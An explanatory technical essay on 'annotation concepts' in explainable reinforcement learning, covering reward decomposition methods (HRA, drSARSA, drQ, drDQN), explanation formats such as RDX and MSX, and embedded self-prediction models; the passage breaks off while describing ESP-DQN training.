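# Annotation Concepts: Building Named Reward Types and Domain Concepts into Neural Networks during Training

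## What annotation concepts are and what it means for a network to use them

An annotation concept is a quantity that a person names before or during a neural network's training. The training then ties this quantity to a particular part of the network. Examples could include "damage to allies" in a war game or "bone spur" for a network that grades x-rays. The hope is that people can then explain the network's decisions in words they chose. Researchers have built such named parts into game-playing agents, image classifiers and language models, usually without calling them annotation concepts.

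Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues give a simple example of the problem in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. An agent driving a car in a racing game swerves because swerving has a higher score than the alternatives. But the score doesn't show whether the swerve brings the car closer to the goal, which earns points, or keeps it from hitting an obstacle, which loses points.

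Suppose the agent scores the swerve at 7 and driving straight on at 4. There may be no obstacle, and the agent may expect 7 points of progress from the swerve and 4 from going straight. Or it may expect 8 points of progress from either action, and a crash penalty of 1 for the swerve and 4 for going straight. The car drives the same way in both cases, but a tester who wants to predict what it will do on an empty track needs to know which explanation is true. If the designer had named "progress" and "crash penalty" in advance and trained the agent to estimate them separately, those estimates would differ between the two cases.

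### Scores, rewards and networks

The score is part of reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) defines reinforcement learning as an agent learning to make a sequence of actions within an environment. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state (here, the car's position and speed), and takes an action. It then receives a reward, a number that the designer's rules assign to what just happened. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

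Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. This is discounting: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the value in the experiments of Juozapaitis and colleagues, a reward of 100 that lies 100 steps away counts as about 37 now. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

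Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the state, a is the action, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E means the average over chance events. The 7 and the 4 above are Q-values. An agent of this type takes the action with the highest Q-value.

In these systems, a neural network computes the Q-values. The network consists of layers of units. Each unit uses adjustable weights to compute one number from the numbers in the previous layer, and the last layer gives the answer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from their targets. If the loss depends only on the final answer, training doesn't require any unit in the middle layers to represent a quantity that a person could name.

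A designer who wants such a unit can add a second loss that grows as the unit's value departs from the named quantity. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) do this to ordinary image classifiers. They resize one layer to have exactly one unit per concept, and add a loss that trains each of these concept units to match its own concept. People have to supply concept labels for the training images, but not for new ones, because the trained network predicts the concepts itself.

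### Where the term comes from

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, launched a programme on explainable AI in May 2017. Eleven teams were to build systems that could explain their outputs, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. One of the eleven, a group of eight computer science professors at Oregon State University led by Alan Fern, received $6.5 million. They were to work first on strategy games like StarCraft and later, possibly, on robots and unmanned aircraft. Their project was called xACT, short for "Explanation-Informed Acceptance Testing of Deep Adaptive Programs" (Gunning, 2017, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). Acceptance testing is the check a buyer makes before putting a system into service, and the project's intended users were test pilots.

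An adaptive program is an ordinary program that leaves some decisions to reinforcement learning. The programmer writes the logic she is sure of and inserts a "choice point" wherever she isn't sure. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues give the example of an agent that has 100 steps to collect fruit on a grid where lightning strikes at random. The programmer declares one choice point with four options (up, down, left, right) and writes a short loop around it. On each pass, the choice point selects a direction, the program moves the agent, and the resulting reward goes back to the choice point for training. In a deep adaptive program, a neural network makes the selection. In the paper, the programmer can also label each reward in the code with a type, such as a lightning strike.

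The program is therefore readable, but the decision networks (dNNs) at its choice points are not. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes how xACT planned to address this. After training, the system would extract a few "x-features" from each dNN, and human experts would attach descriptions to them. Programmers would also annotate reward types and other concepts, which would be "automatically embedded into the dNNs as 'annotation concepts' during learning." Explanations could then use both the x-features and the annotation concepts.

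The x-features are the better documented half of this plan. *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2017) attaches a small extra network to one layer of a trained classifier and reduces that layer's output to a handful of numbers. The extra network is trained so that these numbers reproduce the classifier's answer, retain part of the layer's information, and overlap with one another as little as possible. The classifier stays unchanged. In one application to bird photographs, the method reduced 4,096 numbers to 5 with almost no change in accuracy.

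This procedure doesn't specify what the five numbers should mean, so people have to work that out afterwards from heatmaps that show which region of the image drives each number. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, asked five people to do this for twelve kinds of bird. For most kinds, the annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the important activations unnamed. When the researchers gave each x-feature its most common name, that name fitted only 37% to 77% of the feature's named activations, depending on the bird. The annotators mostly agreed about which activations deserved a name, but agreed much less about the exact wording. The researchers concluded that the precise meanings of the labels "should not be trusted".

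With annotation concepts, the name comes first, and the network is trained to produce something that fits it. This removes the guesswork over heatmaps, but somebody must think of the right concepts beforehand and supply labels or a formula for them. Qi and colleagues deliberately avoided human concepts because a network may one day perform a task in which no human is expert, and people would then run out of concepts to name. The problem can also arise in more ordinary tasks. *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks*, Oregon State University's 2021 account of the project, describes how team member Fuxin Li used an explanation algorithm on a network that recognised COVID-19 in chest x-rays. He found that the network was relying partly on a large letter "R" that marks the right side of the image, which a radiologist would probably not have listed as a concept in advance.

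In reply, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), from the same group, argue in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* that in many applications meaningful features already exist or experts can supply them with reasonable effort, and that heatmaps need subjective interpretation anyway. Both points seem right. Named units can show how much a foreseen factor mattered, but they are poorly suited to finding factors that nobody foresaw.

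Gunning and Aha give annotation concepts only two sentences in their article, one on how they are embedded and one on their use in explanations. They describe a design and say that the team had demonstrated xACT in a custom-built strategy game, but they report no test of annotation concepts as such. Gunning's 2017 system diagram has a box labelled "Annotation Aware Reinforcement Learning" but no results. The published tests used other terms, so a search for "annotation concepts" alone will miss nearly all of the evidence. Erwig and colleagues, whose work the DARPA programme partly funded, and Juozapaitis and colleagues wrote of "reward decomposition", while Lin and colleagues wrote of "embedded self-prediction". *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reported a study with human participants.

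### Side outputs and units on the decision path

Suppose the designers of the racing agent add a unit that reports the risk of a crash, and testing shows that its reports are nearly always right. The car swerves while the gauge reads high. It is tempting to conclude that the car swerved because of the crash risk, but whether that follows depends on the wiring. There are three common arrangements:

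- Side output: crash gauge ← camera image → steering
- Unit on the decision path: camera image → crash gauge → steering
- Unit on the path, with a bypass: camera image → crash gauge → steering, and also camera image → steering

When the gauge is a side output, the network computes both the gauge and the steering from the image, but neither feeds into the other. Overwriting the gauge with any value would therefore leave the steering unchanged. Koh and colleagues make this point about classifiers that predict concepts alongside their main answer. Lin and colleagues make it about agents, arguing that predictions learned beside an agent cannot soundly explain its preferences, "since the agent may not consider" them.

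Even if the crash gauge is highly accurate, the steering may not depend on the information it reports. A camera image contains enough information to compute many facts, including the number of spectators in the stands. A side output could be trained to count spectators very accurately, but nobody would cite its count as the reason for a swerve. The crash gauge's name makes it sound like a more plausible reason, but its accuracy also shows only that the information is available in the image.

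A side output can still affect the network through training. It usually shares early layers with the main output, so its loss changes weights that the main output also uses. In a task with 200 bird species, Koh and colleagues found that a standard classifier got 17.5% of test images wrong, while one also trained to predict the birds' attributes as a side output got 16.2% wrong. Learning the attributes probably led the shared layers to better features. But the species prediction did not run through the attribute outputs, so correcting a mistaken attribute would not have changed it. Evidence that a concept helped during training therefore doesn't show that the network's decision uses the concept unit.

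Placing a concept unit on the path to the output lets the network use it, but how much the network does so depends on the combining function, the part that turns concept units into a decision or a value. If the units hold separate reward types and the combining function simply adds them up, every unit contributes to the total. If the combining function is itself a trained network, as in the agents of Lin and colleagues, training could leave its output almost unaffected by one of the units. With a bypass, the network could also compute the steering directly from the image, without using the unit at all. Overwriting the unit would then be a less clear test of whether the network uses the concept, because the original information still arrives through the bypass.

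A workable definition is that a network uses a concept unit to the extent that changing the unit's value, with the input held fixed, changes the decision. Use in this sense doesn't imply that the concept causes the outcome in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling in an arthritic knee. Swelling might accompany severe arthritis without causing it, so inducing swelling in a patient would leave the disease as it was. A network could still rely heavily on its "swelling" unit, and correcting that unit could improve its grading of the arthritis.

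### Four questions for the evidence

Showing that named units explain a network's decisions requires answering four questions, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next.

1. Is the unit accurate? Researchers compare its value with the true quantity on data that the network did not train on. The check is only as good as the data. If every crash in the test set happens in the rain, a rain detector will pass as a crash gauge.

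2. Does the decision depend on it? Sometimes the structure of the network settles this, as when the Q-value is by definition the sum of its named parts. Otherwise somebody has to overwrite or remove the unit and see what happens. An inaccurate unit can pass this test easily: the car may swerve faithfully in response to a gauge that is wrong.

3. Does it carry only what its name says? A loss that rewards a unit for predicting "bone spur" does not penalise it for carrying other information as well, and the rest of the network may exploit the surplus. The usual term is leakage, and it is the complaint behind the title of *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

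4. Does it help a person? Here only experiments with people will do, a point on which Gunning and Aha are firm. The DARPA programme planned to compare users who received full explanations with users who received partial ones or none, and with users of a conventional system that could not explain itself. Its measures included how satisfied people were with an explanation, how well they could predict the system's behaviour, and how well they did the task. These can diverge. Someone may find a bar chart of "progress" and "crash penalty" perfectly clear and still guess wrong about the next bend.

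## Proofs and exact checks for separately learned reward types

Reward types are the easiest annotation concepts to supply because nobody has to label any data. The designer wrote the rules that assign rewards, so the program can record which rule produced each reward. An agent can then learn a separate Q-value for each type and choose actions by comparing the sums of these values, so the named values determine every choice. They may still be inaccurate, and their accuracy depends largely on one term in the rule that trains them.

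### Tagging rewards with types

To add reward types to the fruit-collection program of Erwig and colleagues, the programmer makes two changes. First, the programmer writes a label next to the number wherever the program generates a reward. Eating a fruit then produces the fruit's location and +2, and a lightning strike produces "Lightning Strike" and −1. Second, the programmer adds a short loop that passes each labelled reward to the choice point. The eight fruit locations and lightning give the program nine reward types. The agent still tries to maximise the total reward.

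The choice point learns one Q-function per type, so the lightning Q-value of "right" counts only future lightning penalties. In one position that Erwig and colleagues examined, the undivided Q-values showed only that right was the best move. The components also showed that right had a higher expected reward than down from almost every fruit, and a lower risk of lightning.

Many existing tasks need even less work. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues tried reward decomposition on eight standard control tasks in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). The code for these tasks already computed the reward as a sum of parts but gave agents only the total, so the researchers changed it to report the parts too. For a simulated two-legged robot, the parts are forward progress, steadiness of the head, and penalties for using the motors and for falling.

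A language model can also identify the components of a reward function written in Python and rewrite the function to return each one separately, as *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes. The component names depend on how the model interprets the code, but a programmer can at least check the arithmetic by running both versions on the same episodes and comparing the total rewards.

### Why the component Q-values add up to the total

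Write r_c,t for the reward of type c at step t. The total reward at each step is the sum over types, so the Q-value can be rearranged:

Q(s, a) = E[Σ_t γᵗ r_t]
= E[Σ_t γᵗ Σ_c r_c,t]
= Σ_c E[Σ_t γᵗ r_c,t]
= Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The second line replaces the total reward with its parts. The third swaps the two sums and uses the fact that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. This holds even when the parts depend on one another, as progress and crashes surely do. Each part can be any function of the situation, however complicated, as long as the parts are added together at the end.

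The derivation requires every average to run over the same future, with the same policy choosing the actions. Suppose we calculate the "progress" value for a driver who never brakes and the "crash penalty" value for a driver who brakes at every bend. Each value may be correct, but their sum is not the total value for either driver.

Designers can also give each type a weight, so that the Q-value is the weighted sum of the components. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) does this for footballers' actions, with components for shot value, the end of a possession and time on the ball in the attacking third. An analyst can later change the weights and immediately calculate new totals. But the components still describe play under the old policy, and a team retrained with the new weights would play differently. The paper therefore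 treats reweighting only as a test of how sensitive the fixed values are to the weights.

The sum also determines how much the agent relies on each named value. If someone overwrites one action's lightning value with a number 1 higher, that action's total rises by exactly 1, and the agent switches to that action if its total becomes the highest. The input affects the decision only through the named values. However, a component affects the choice only if its value differs between actions. A type that contributes 50 points to every available action has no influence, despite its large value. MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate this with a component whose value hardly varies from one action to the next.

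This guarantee applies only to agents that pick the action with the highest sum. MacGlashan and colleagues used agents in which a separate policy network reads the state and chooses the action directly. The component Q-values train this network, but after training, overwriting one of them would not change the next action. In such agents, the values are closer to the side outputs described in the previous section.

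### Three rules for learning the components

An agent can't wait to see the whole future before it adjusts an estimate. Q-learning and its relatives instead move each estimate towards a target made of the reward just received and the agent's own estimate for the next state. For reward type c, the target is

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the agent supposedly takes there. Juozapaitis and colleagues set out three methods that share this target and differ only in how they pick a′.

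| Method | Next action a′ used for type c | What Q_c comes to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| HRA (hybrid reward architecture) | The action with the highest Q_c | Reward of type c if the agent pursued type c alone |
| drSARSA (decomposed reward SARSA) | The action the agent takes next, including random exploration | Reward of type c under the exploring policy |
| drQ (decomposed reward Q-learning) | The action with the highest sum over all types | Reward of type c under the policy that maximises the total |

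An invented case with the racing agent shows the difference. After a swerve, which earns nothing by itself, the car can go left or right. Left is worth 5 in progress and −4 in crash penalty, for a total of 1. Right is worth 2 in progress and 0 in crash penalty, for a total of 2.

- HRA takes the 5 from the left branch and the 0 from the right. With γ = 0.99, the swerve's targets are 4.95 for progress and 0 for the crash penalty, or 4.95 together.
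- drQ uses the right branch for both types, because right has the higher total. The targets are 1.98 and 0.
- drSARSA also uses the right branch on most passes. On a pass when the agent happens to explore left, the targets are 4.95 and −3.96.

No route gives the car 4.95. HRA has added up the best parts of two different futures.

### HRA and the agent that waits beside the treasure

The sum of each type's best value is never less than the best value of the sum, and it is greater whenever the types favour different actions. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reported that separate Q-learning for each part of the reward leads to suboptimal behaviour overall. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, knew of this work but accepted this drawback because they wanted agents that learn faster,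 and a value that covers one fruit is much simpler to learn than one that covers every fruit. Their architecture, HRA, clearly beat a standard agent built on the same network on a fruit-collection task, and it exceeded human scores in the game Ms. Pac-Man. They also stated that HRA's summed target is "generally not consistent", meaning that an agent acting on it may not behave optimally.

That trade-off looks much worse for explanation, as Juozapaitis and colleagues show in Cliffworld, a small grid containing cliffs, monsters, gold bars and two treasures. The agent loses 10 points for stepping onto a cliff and gains 10 for a gold bar. The upper treasure is worth 1 point and the lower one 15. An episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, a monster or a treasure. The best route goes around the cliffs and along them to the lower treasure.

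An HRA agent standing directly below this treasure moves right, into the wall. It stays where it is, moves right again, and carries on until time runs out. Its component values explain this odd behaviour. Moving up ends the episode with 15 points of treasure and no gold. Moving right only wastes a step:

- Up: 15 treasure + 0 gold = 15
- Right: 0.99 × 15 treasure + imagined gold = 14.85 + imagined gold

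The treasure value of moving right assumes that the agent will go up on the next step. The gold value assumes that it will instead set off for the gold among the cliffs, ignoring the cliffs because falls belong to another reward type. The agent cannot do both, but HRA adds the two values, so the agent waits whenever the imagined gold is worth more than 0.15. With a discount factor of 0.99, even a single gold bar 400 steps away would be worth more than 0.15. On the next step, the agent faces the same comparison and makes the same choice.

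drQ calculates both values of moving right on the assumption that the agent then takes the best overall action, which is to go up and take the treasure. The gold value is therefore 0 and waiting is worth 14.85, so the agent takes the 15.

The problem in Cliffworld can also arise in other environments. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call states of this kind attractors and work out when they arise. Suppose an agent can reach one of two goals, worth r₁ and r₂, and reaching either ends the episode. Under HRA's rule, waiting is worth γ(r₁ + r₂), as if the agent could still reach both goals. The agent waits forever if this exceeds both r₁ and r₂. For two equal goals, this happens with any discount factor γ above 0.5, and most designers choose one well above that.

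This can happen even when the episode doesn't end at a goal. Laroche and colleagues place an agent between three fruits, where moving towards one means moving away from the other two. Under HRA's rule, bumping into a wall is worth 3γ² and moving towards a fruit is worth γ + 2γ³. At γ = 0.9 these are 2.43 and 2.36, so the agent stays by the wall. In their test game, a simplified Pac-Man with fruit and two ghosts, an agent trained this way with γ = 0.9 went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close.

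Lowering the discount factor can stop the agent from waiting, and with γ = 0.4 the same agent played almost perfectly. Laroche and colleagues prove that a state cannot be an attractor if every move can be undone, no reward is negative and γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. For four directions the limit is one third. But at γ = 0.4 a fruit five steps away counts for about a hundredth of its value, so the agent is very short-sighted. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, agents trained at γ = 0.9 with the rule later named drQ did better than these short-sighted agents, even when the drQ agents' noise had 100 times the variance.

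### drSARSA and the exploring policy

Russell and Zimdars avoided the inconsistency by having every component learn from the action that the agent actually takes next. All the components then describe a single policy, so they add up correctly, and standard results for SARSA, the undivided version of the rule, also apply to each component. Erwig and colleagues used this method for the fruit-collection program.

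However, this policy includes exploration, which can distort the explanation. During training, the agent takes a random action with some small probability ε to learn what the alternatives are worth. After training, it usually stops exploring. With ε = 0.1 and four directions, an agent walking along a cliff edge steps off by accident about once in 40 moves. If each fall loses 10 points, each move along the edge adds roughly −0.25 to the agent's cliff value. A tester would see this cliff penalty in the explanation, although the finished agent never takes that random step. Some participants in a later experiment noticed a distortion of this sort.

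Making ε very small to fix this could make the explanations less accurate. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that explanations compare the chosen action with a rejected one, and that the agent learns accurate values for rejected actions only by sometimes trying them.

A related option avoids this tension between learning and exploring. Van Seijen and colleagues also trained every component to predict what would follow if the agent moved entirely at random. Those components add up exactly because they again share one policy, and on the fruit-collection task HRA performed better with this target than with the usual one. However, the values are poor explanations because they describe an agent that nobody intends to run. They can also distort behaviour. In the simplified Pac-Man game, Laroche and colleagues found that an agent acting on such values stayed too far from the ghosts to collect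 all the fruit, since a player moving at random near a ghost is in real danger.

### The convergence theorem for drQ

drQ lets the agent explore but calculates every target as if exploration stopped at the next step. It originated as a method for teams of cooperating agents, and Juozapaitis and colleagues reinterpreted the agents as reward types. Laroche and colleagues had studied the same rule under the name "empathic" planning, and *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes a further method, RD², that picks the next action in the same way.

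Adding up the drQ targets over all types shows why the total is safe:

Σ_c [r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)] = r + γ Σ_c Q_c(s′, a⁺) = r + γ max_a Q(s′, a)

Here a⁺ is the action with the highest sum. The right-hand side is the target of ordinary Q-learning. When the values are stored in a table, the total under drQ therefore changes exactly as it would without splitting the reward, so the known proof that Q-learning finds the optimal values also applies to it. Laroche and colleagues use the same step to show that the summed values are optimal when every type's learner sees the full state.

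An explanation also needs the parts to be right, and a correct total doesn't ensure that. If "progress" were 3 too high and "crash penalty" 3 too low, the car would drive perfectly and its explanations would be wrong. The theorem of Juozapaitis and colleagues closes this gap. It states that, with probability 1, every component Q_c(s, a) converges to its true value under the optimal policy. The conditions are the standard ones for Q-learning:

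- There are finitely many states and actions, and a table holds a separate entry for each combination and reward type.
- The agent updates every combination infinitely often.
- The learning rates α_t, which set how far each update moves an entry, satisfy Σα_t = ∞ and Σα_t² < ∞. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on qualify. The steps add up to enough to correct any starting error, yet shrink fast enough for chance variation to average out.

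The usual proof that Q-learning converges relies on a contraction, meaning that each round of updates shrinks the largest error, in expectation, by at least the factor γ. This doesn't carry over directly to the components of drQ, because early in training a small change in the gold estimate can alter which action has the highest sum, and the treasure target then jumps to a different branch. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that a contraction exists after a finite number of updates. Intuitively, by then the totals are accurate enough that the best action in each state no longer changes, so each component only has to learn the value of one fixed policy.

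If two actions tie for best, the "correct" components depend on how the agent breaks the tie, because two optimal policies can have the same total but different components, such as 8 − 1 and 7 − 0.

Requiring each component to see the full state also removes an advantage of HRA, which learned quickly partly because designers could show each component only what concerned it, such as the agent's position and one fruit. A component with so narrow a view lacks the information needed to determine which action will have the highest sum. Laroche and colleagues therefore give no guarantee for that case, although the method still came close to optimal play in their game.

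### From tables to neural networks

A table is out of the question for most interesting tasks. The simplified Pac-Man game alone has about 10²⁸ states. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore also define drDQN, in which a neural network with weights θ_c estimates each component. Training minimises a loss for every reward type over a batch of stored experiences, numbered i:

L(θ_c) = Σ_i (y_c,i − Q_c(s_i, a_i; θ_c))²

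y_c,i = r_c,i + γQ_c(s′_i, a⁺_i; θ′_c)

a⁺_i = the action a′ with the highest Σ_c Q_c(s′_i, a′; θ′_c)

If the episode ended at that step, the target y is the reward r_c,i. The weights θ′_c are an older copy of θ_c, which the algorithm refreshes from time to time so that the targets don't shift with every update. Replacing a⁺ with the action that has the highest estimated value for each type gives the network version of HRA, and sampling a⁺ from the exploring policy gives the network version of drSARSA.

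The theorem does not cover this loss. An update to a table changes one entry, but an update to a network changes weights that many states share, so correcting the gold value in one cell can make it less accurate in another.

Because Cliffworld is small, Juozapaitis and colleagues could calculate the exact component Q-values of the agent's current policy from the known rules of the grid. They did this at successive points in training and measured the average absolute difference between the exact and learned values. For drDQN and the network version of drSARSA, the difference fell almost to zero, and both agents found the optimal route in learning curves averaged over five runs. HRA's learned values remained far from the exact values for its own policy. A version of the grid with random slips in movement gave similar results.

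This is good evidence that the three methods behave as the theory predicts, but weak evidence about deep networks. The Cliffworld networks were linear, and their input had one slot for each cell of the grid. Each combination of cell and action had its own weight, so the network was effectively a table. Van Seijen and colleagues say the same of their own linear components with this kind of input. In Lunar Lander, a harder task where the network had a hidden layer, drDQN learned to land safely, but safe landings don't show that every component is accurate.

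Theory gives little assurance about the cases in between. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) studies agents whose Q-value is a weighted sum of fixed features, a much simpler model than a neural network. In one example, the right weights would reproduce the true Q-function exactly, but training can still settle on either of two solutions. Of ten simulated runs from the same starting point, nine reached one solution and one reached the other. If every drQ component uses the same fixed features, their sum again follows the ordinary Q-learning update, so splitting the reward can't remove the problem.

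Splitting the reward can make learning harder. In Ant, a simulated walking task, the decomposed agent of MacGlashan and colleagues did much worse than an undivided one. They traced the difference to rare episodes that ended early. When an episode ends, the robot stops receiving progress rewards, survival bonuses and motor penalties, so the learning target for every component jumps at once. The agent had seen few examples of this in training, and its errors were very large. The undivided agent was probably affected less because the lost progress rewards and the avoided penalties partly cancelled in its single total. In a version of the task that never ended early, the two agents performed much more alike.

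CAGrad, a method that balances the training signals from different components, largely repaired the damage. With it, the decomposed agents slightly outperformed undivided ones overall on the eight tasks. But it slowed training, which on one walking task ran at 26 steps per second with CAGrad, compared with 142 for decomposition without it and 174 for the undivided agent.

### Comparing two actions

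Component Q-values become explanations when someone asks why the agent preferred one action to another. Erwig and colleagues define the reward difference explanation (RDX) as the list of differences between the two actions' components:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason to choose a₁, and a negative one is a reason to choose a₂. Any amount that both actions share cancels out. The appendix to *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from an Atari agent with two reward types, "Gopher" and "Ground". Moving left scored 0.882 for Gopher and 0.683 for Ground, and moving left while firing scored 0.486 and 0.730. The RDX is therefore +0.396 for Gopher and −0.047 for Ground. The agent moved left without firing because of the higher Gopher score, despite a slightly lower Ground score.

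With two types the list is short enough to read. With nine or twenty, a person may need a shorter version, and the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) provides one. Take an invented choice by the racing agent, with five reward types:

| Reward type | Swerve | Straight on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 14 | 8 | +6 |
| Crash penalty | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Tyre wear | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Fuel cost | −6 | −2 | −4 |
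| Passenger comfort | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| Total | 2 | −1 | +3 |

The disadvantages of swerving add up to 4 + 3 = 7. The positive part of the MSX is the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds this. Progress alone gives 6, which is too little. Progress and crash penalty together give 9, so the positive part is {6, 3}, which leaves out tyre wear. The set is easy to find by adding advantages from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds the total disadvantage.

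Juozapaitis and colleagues added a negative part to show why the explanation mentions the crash penalty even though progress is so much larger. The negative part is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds what is left of the positive part after removing its smallest advantage. Here, that remainder is 9 − 3 = 6. Fuel cost alone is 4, but fuel cost and comfort together make 7, so the explanation needs both. Someone who saw only the fuel cost would think that progress was sufficient by itself.

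Erwig and colleagues checked how much shorter these explanations are in practice. In one fruit-collection position, moving right rather than up had four disadvantages totalling 0.20, and its three largest advantages totalled 0.22, so the MSX had three reasons. For moving right rather than left, a single fruit worth 0.14 outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. Under an optimal policy, one reward type out of a possible eight was sufficient for the vast majority of action pairs.

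These explanations are short partly because they compare only two actions. An earlier definition by Khan, Poupart and Black required proof that the chosen action beats every alternative, which often takes more reasons. The number of reasons also depends on how finely the designer divides the reward. If she split the racing agent's progress into three sections of track worth +2 each, the positive part of the MSX would grow from two reasons to four without changing how the car drives. Results from one small grid with one set of labels therefore can't establish how short explanations will be elsewhere.

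An MSX proves that the agent's own numbers favour one action, but it is only as accurate as those numbers. In Cliffworld, the HRA agent's MSX for moving into the wall would clearly show a large advantage in gold outweighing a disadvantage of 0.15 in treasure. It would correctly explain why the agent chose that move, but it would be wrong as a forecast of what the agent will collect.

Even an accurate component shows only how much of a named reward the agent expects, not how the network computes that value from the screen or the sensors. Saulières accordingly discusses reward decomposition among methods that explain the choice of a particular action. An accurate "crash penalty" value could respond to the obstacle or to a warning sign that always stands beside it, and the RDX would be the same in both cases. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* therefore adds saliency methods,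 which produce heatmaps of the inputs that matter to a network, to the reward bars.

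## Proofs and training experiments for named predictions of the future

Reward types can cover only what the reward rules mention. In Tug of War, a strategy game that Lin and colleagues built inside StarCraft II, the agent receives 1 point for a win and nothing for a loss. Splitting this reward by type would give only one type, "winning", so every explanation would be that the agent expected to win. A player would rather know which base is about to take damage, and from which enemy units. Lin and colleagues therefore let the designer name any feature that the program can measure, and the agent computes its Q-values from predictions of those features.

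### Predicting features instead of rewards

A general value function (GVF) predicts how much of a chosen feature will accumulate in future. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, proposed a system for robots in which many independent learners, called demons, each learn one such prediction. The definition is that of a Q-value with the feature F in place of the reward:

Q_F(s, a) = E[F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + …]

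As with a Q-value, the average assumes a particular policy after the first action. With several named features, F and Q_F are both lists of numbers.

Lin and colleagues use two kinds of features. An indicator feature equals 1 while some condition holds and 0 otherwise, so its GVF is the discounted time the agent will spend in that condition, such as being in a region of the map. A delta feature is the change in a variable at each step, such as a drop in altitude or damage to a base.

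Discounting makes the name of a delta feature slightly inaccurate. If a spacecraft descends 10 metres in 10 steps, the changes in altitude add up to −10, but with γ = 0.99 the GVF is −9.6. If the same descent takes 100 steps, the GVF is −6.3. A reader who takes "future change in altitude" literally would think the slower craft would stop higher up.

The discount can also vary with the situation, as *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) describes. If the feature is 1 at every step and accumulation stops when a machine breaks down, the GVF is the number of steps the machine is expected to last.

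### Why Q-values alone can't supply the predictions

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves that an ordinary agent's Q-values don't contain enough information to work out its expectations after training. In the paper's example, an agent can take an upper or a lower route, and each ends in a reward of 2. The value of the starting position is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't show which route the agent will follow.

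The proposed solution is a "belief map", a table of how often the agent expects to visit each state and take each action there. Every time training updates a Q-value, it updates the map in the same way, using the same next action. If the map and the Q-table both start at zero, multiplying the expected visits by their rewards and adding the results gives exactly the Q-value at every point in training. Deep networks start from random weights, so the guarantee doesn't extend to them.

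The proof rules out only reconstruction from Q-values. A developer with a simulator can still run the finished agent and count what happens, but those runs may differ from what the agent learned to predict. For example, Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of experiences. Its belief map overstated the risk of going bust after another card, which explained why the agent stopped drawing early.

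The belief map is still a side output, because the agent chooses its actions from the Q-values without using the map. Lin and colleagues wanted the predictions to determine the agent's actions.

### The embedded self-prediction model

Their embedded self-prediction (ESP) model has two networks in sequence. The first takes the state and a possible action and outputs one GVF per named feature. The second is the combining function C, which turns these numbers into a Q-value:

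Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Q-values depend only on the predictions, so two actions with identical predictions always receive the same Q-value. The reward decomposition in the previous section is a special case in which the features are the reward types and C adds them up.

A sum is often too simple. In Tug of War, for example, damage matters mostly because a base falls when its health runs out, so the same extra damage can be decisive or irrelevant. A trained network can learn such thresholds.

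Even a flexible combining function is limited by its inputs. Suppose one action is certain to remove half of a base's health, while another has an even chance of removing none or all of it. Both have the same expected damage, but only the second risks losing the base. No combining function could distinguish them from a prediction of expected damage alone. Lin and colleagues therefore add features that describe how the game ends, such as which base has the lowest health.

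*Learning predictive representations in autonomous driving to improve deep reinforcement learning* (2020) also feeds engineered GVF predictions directly into a controller and credits this design with "some transparency".

### Training two parts that depend on each other

The GVFs have to predict what will happen under the agent's own policy, but that policy depends on the Q-values, which depend on the GVFs. Any change to the predictions can therefore change the agent's behaviour and make the predictions out of date.

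The training algorithm, ESP-DQN, handles this circularity with the device that drDQN uses, an older copy of the networks that supplies the targets. For each stored experience, the copy selects the next action a⁺ with the highest Q-value. Both parts then use this action:

- GVF target: F + γQ′_F(s′, a⁺)
- Q-value target: r + βQ′(s′, a⁺)

The prime on Q′_F and Q′ marks the older copy, and β is the discount factor for reward. In Tug of War, the algorithm refreshed the copy every 6,000 steps.

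The GVF network learns only from the error in its feature predictions, and the reward loss updates only the combining function, which takes the GVFs as fixed inputs.

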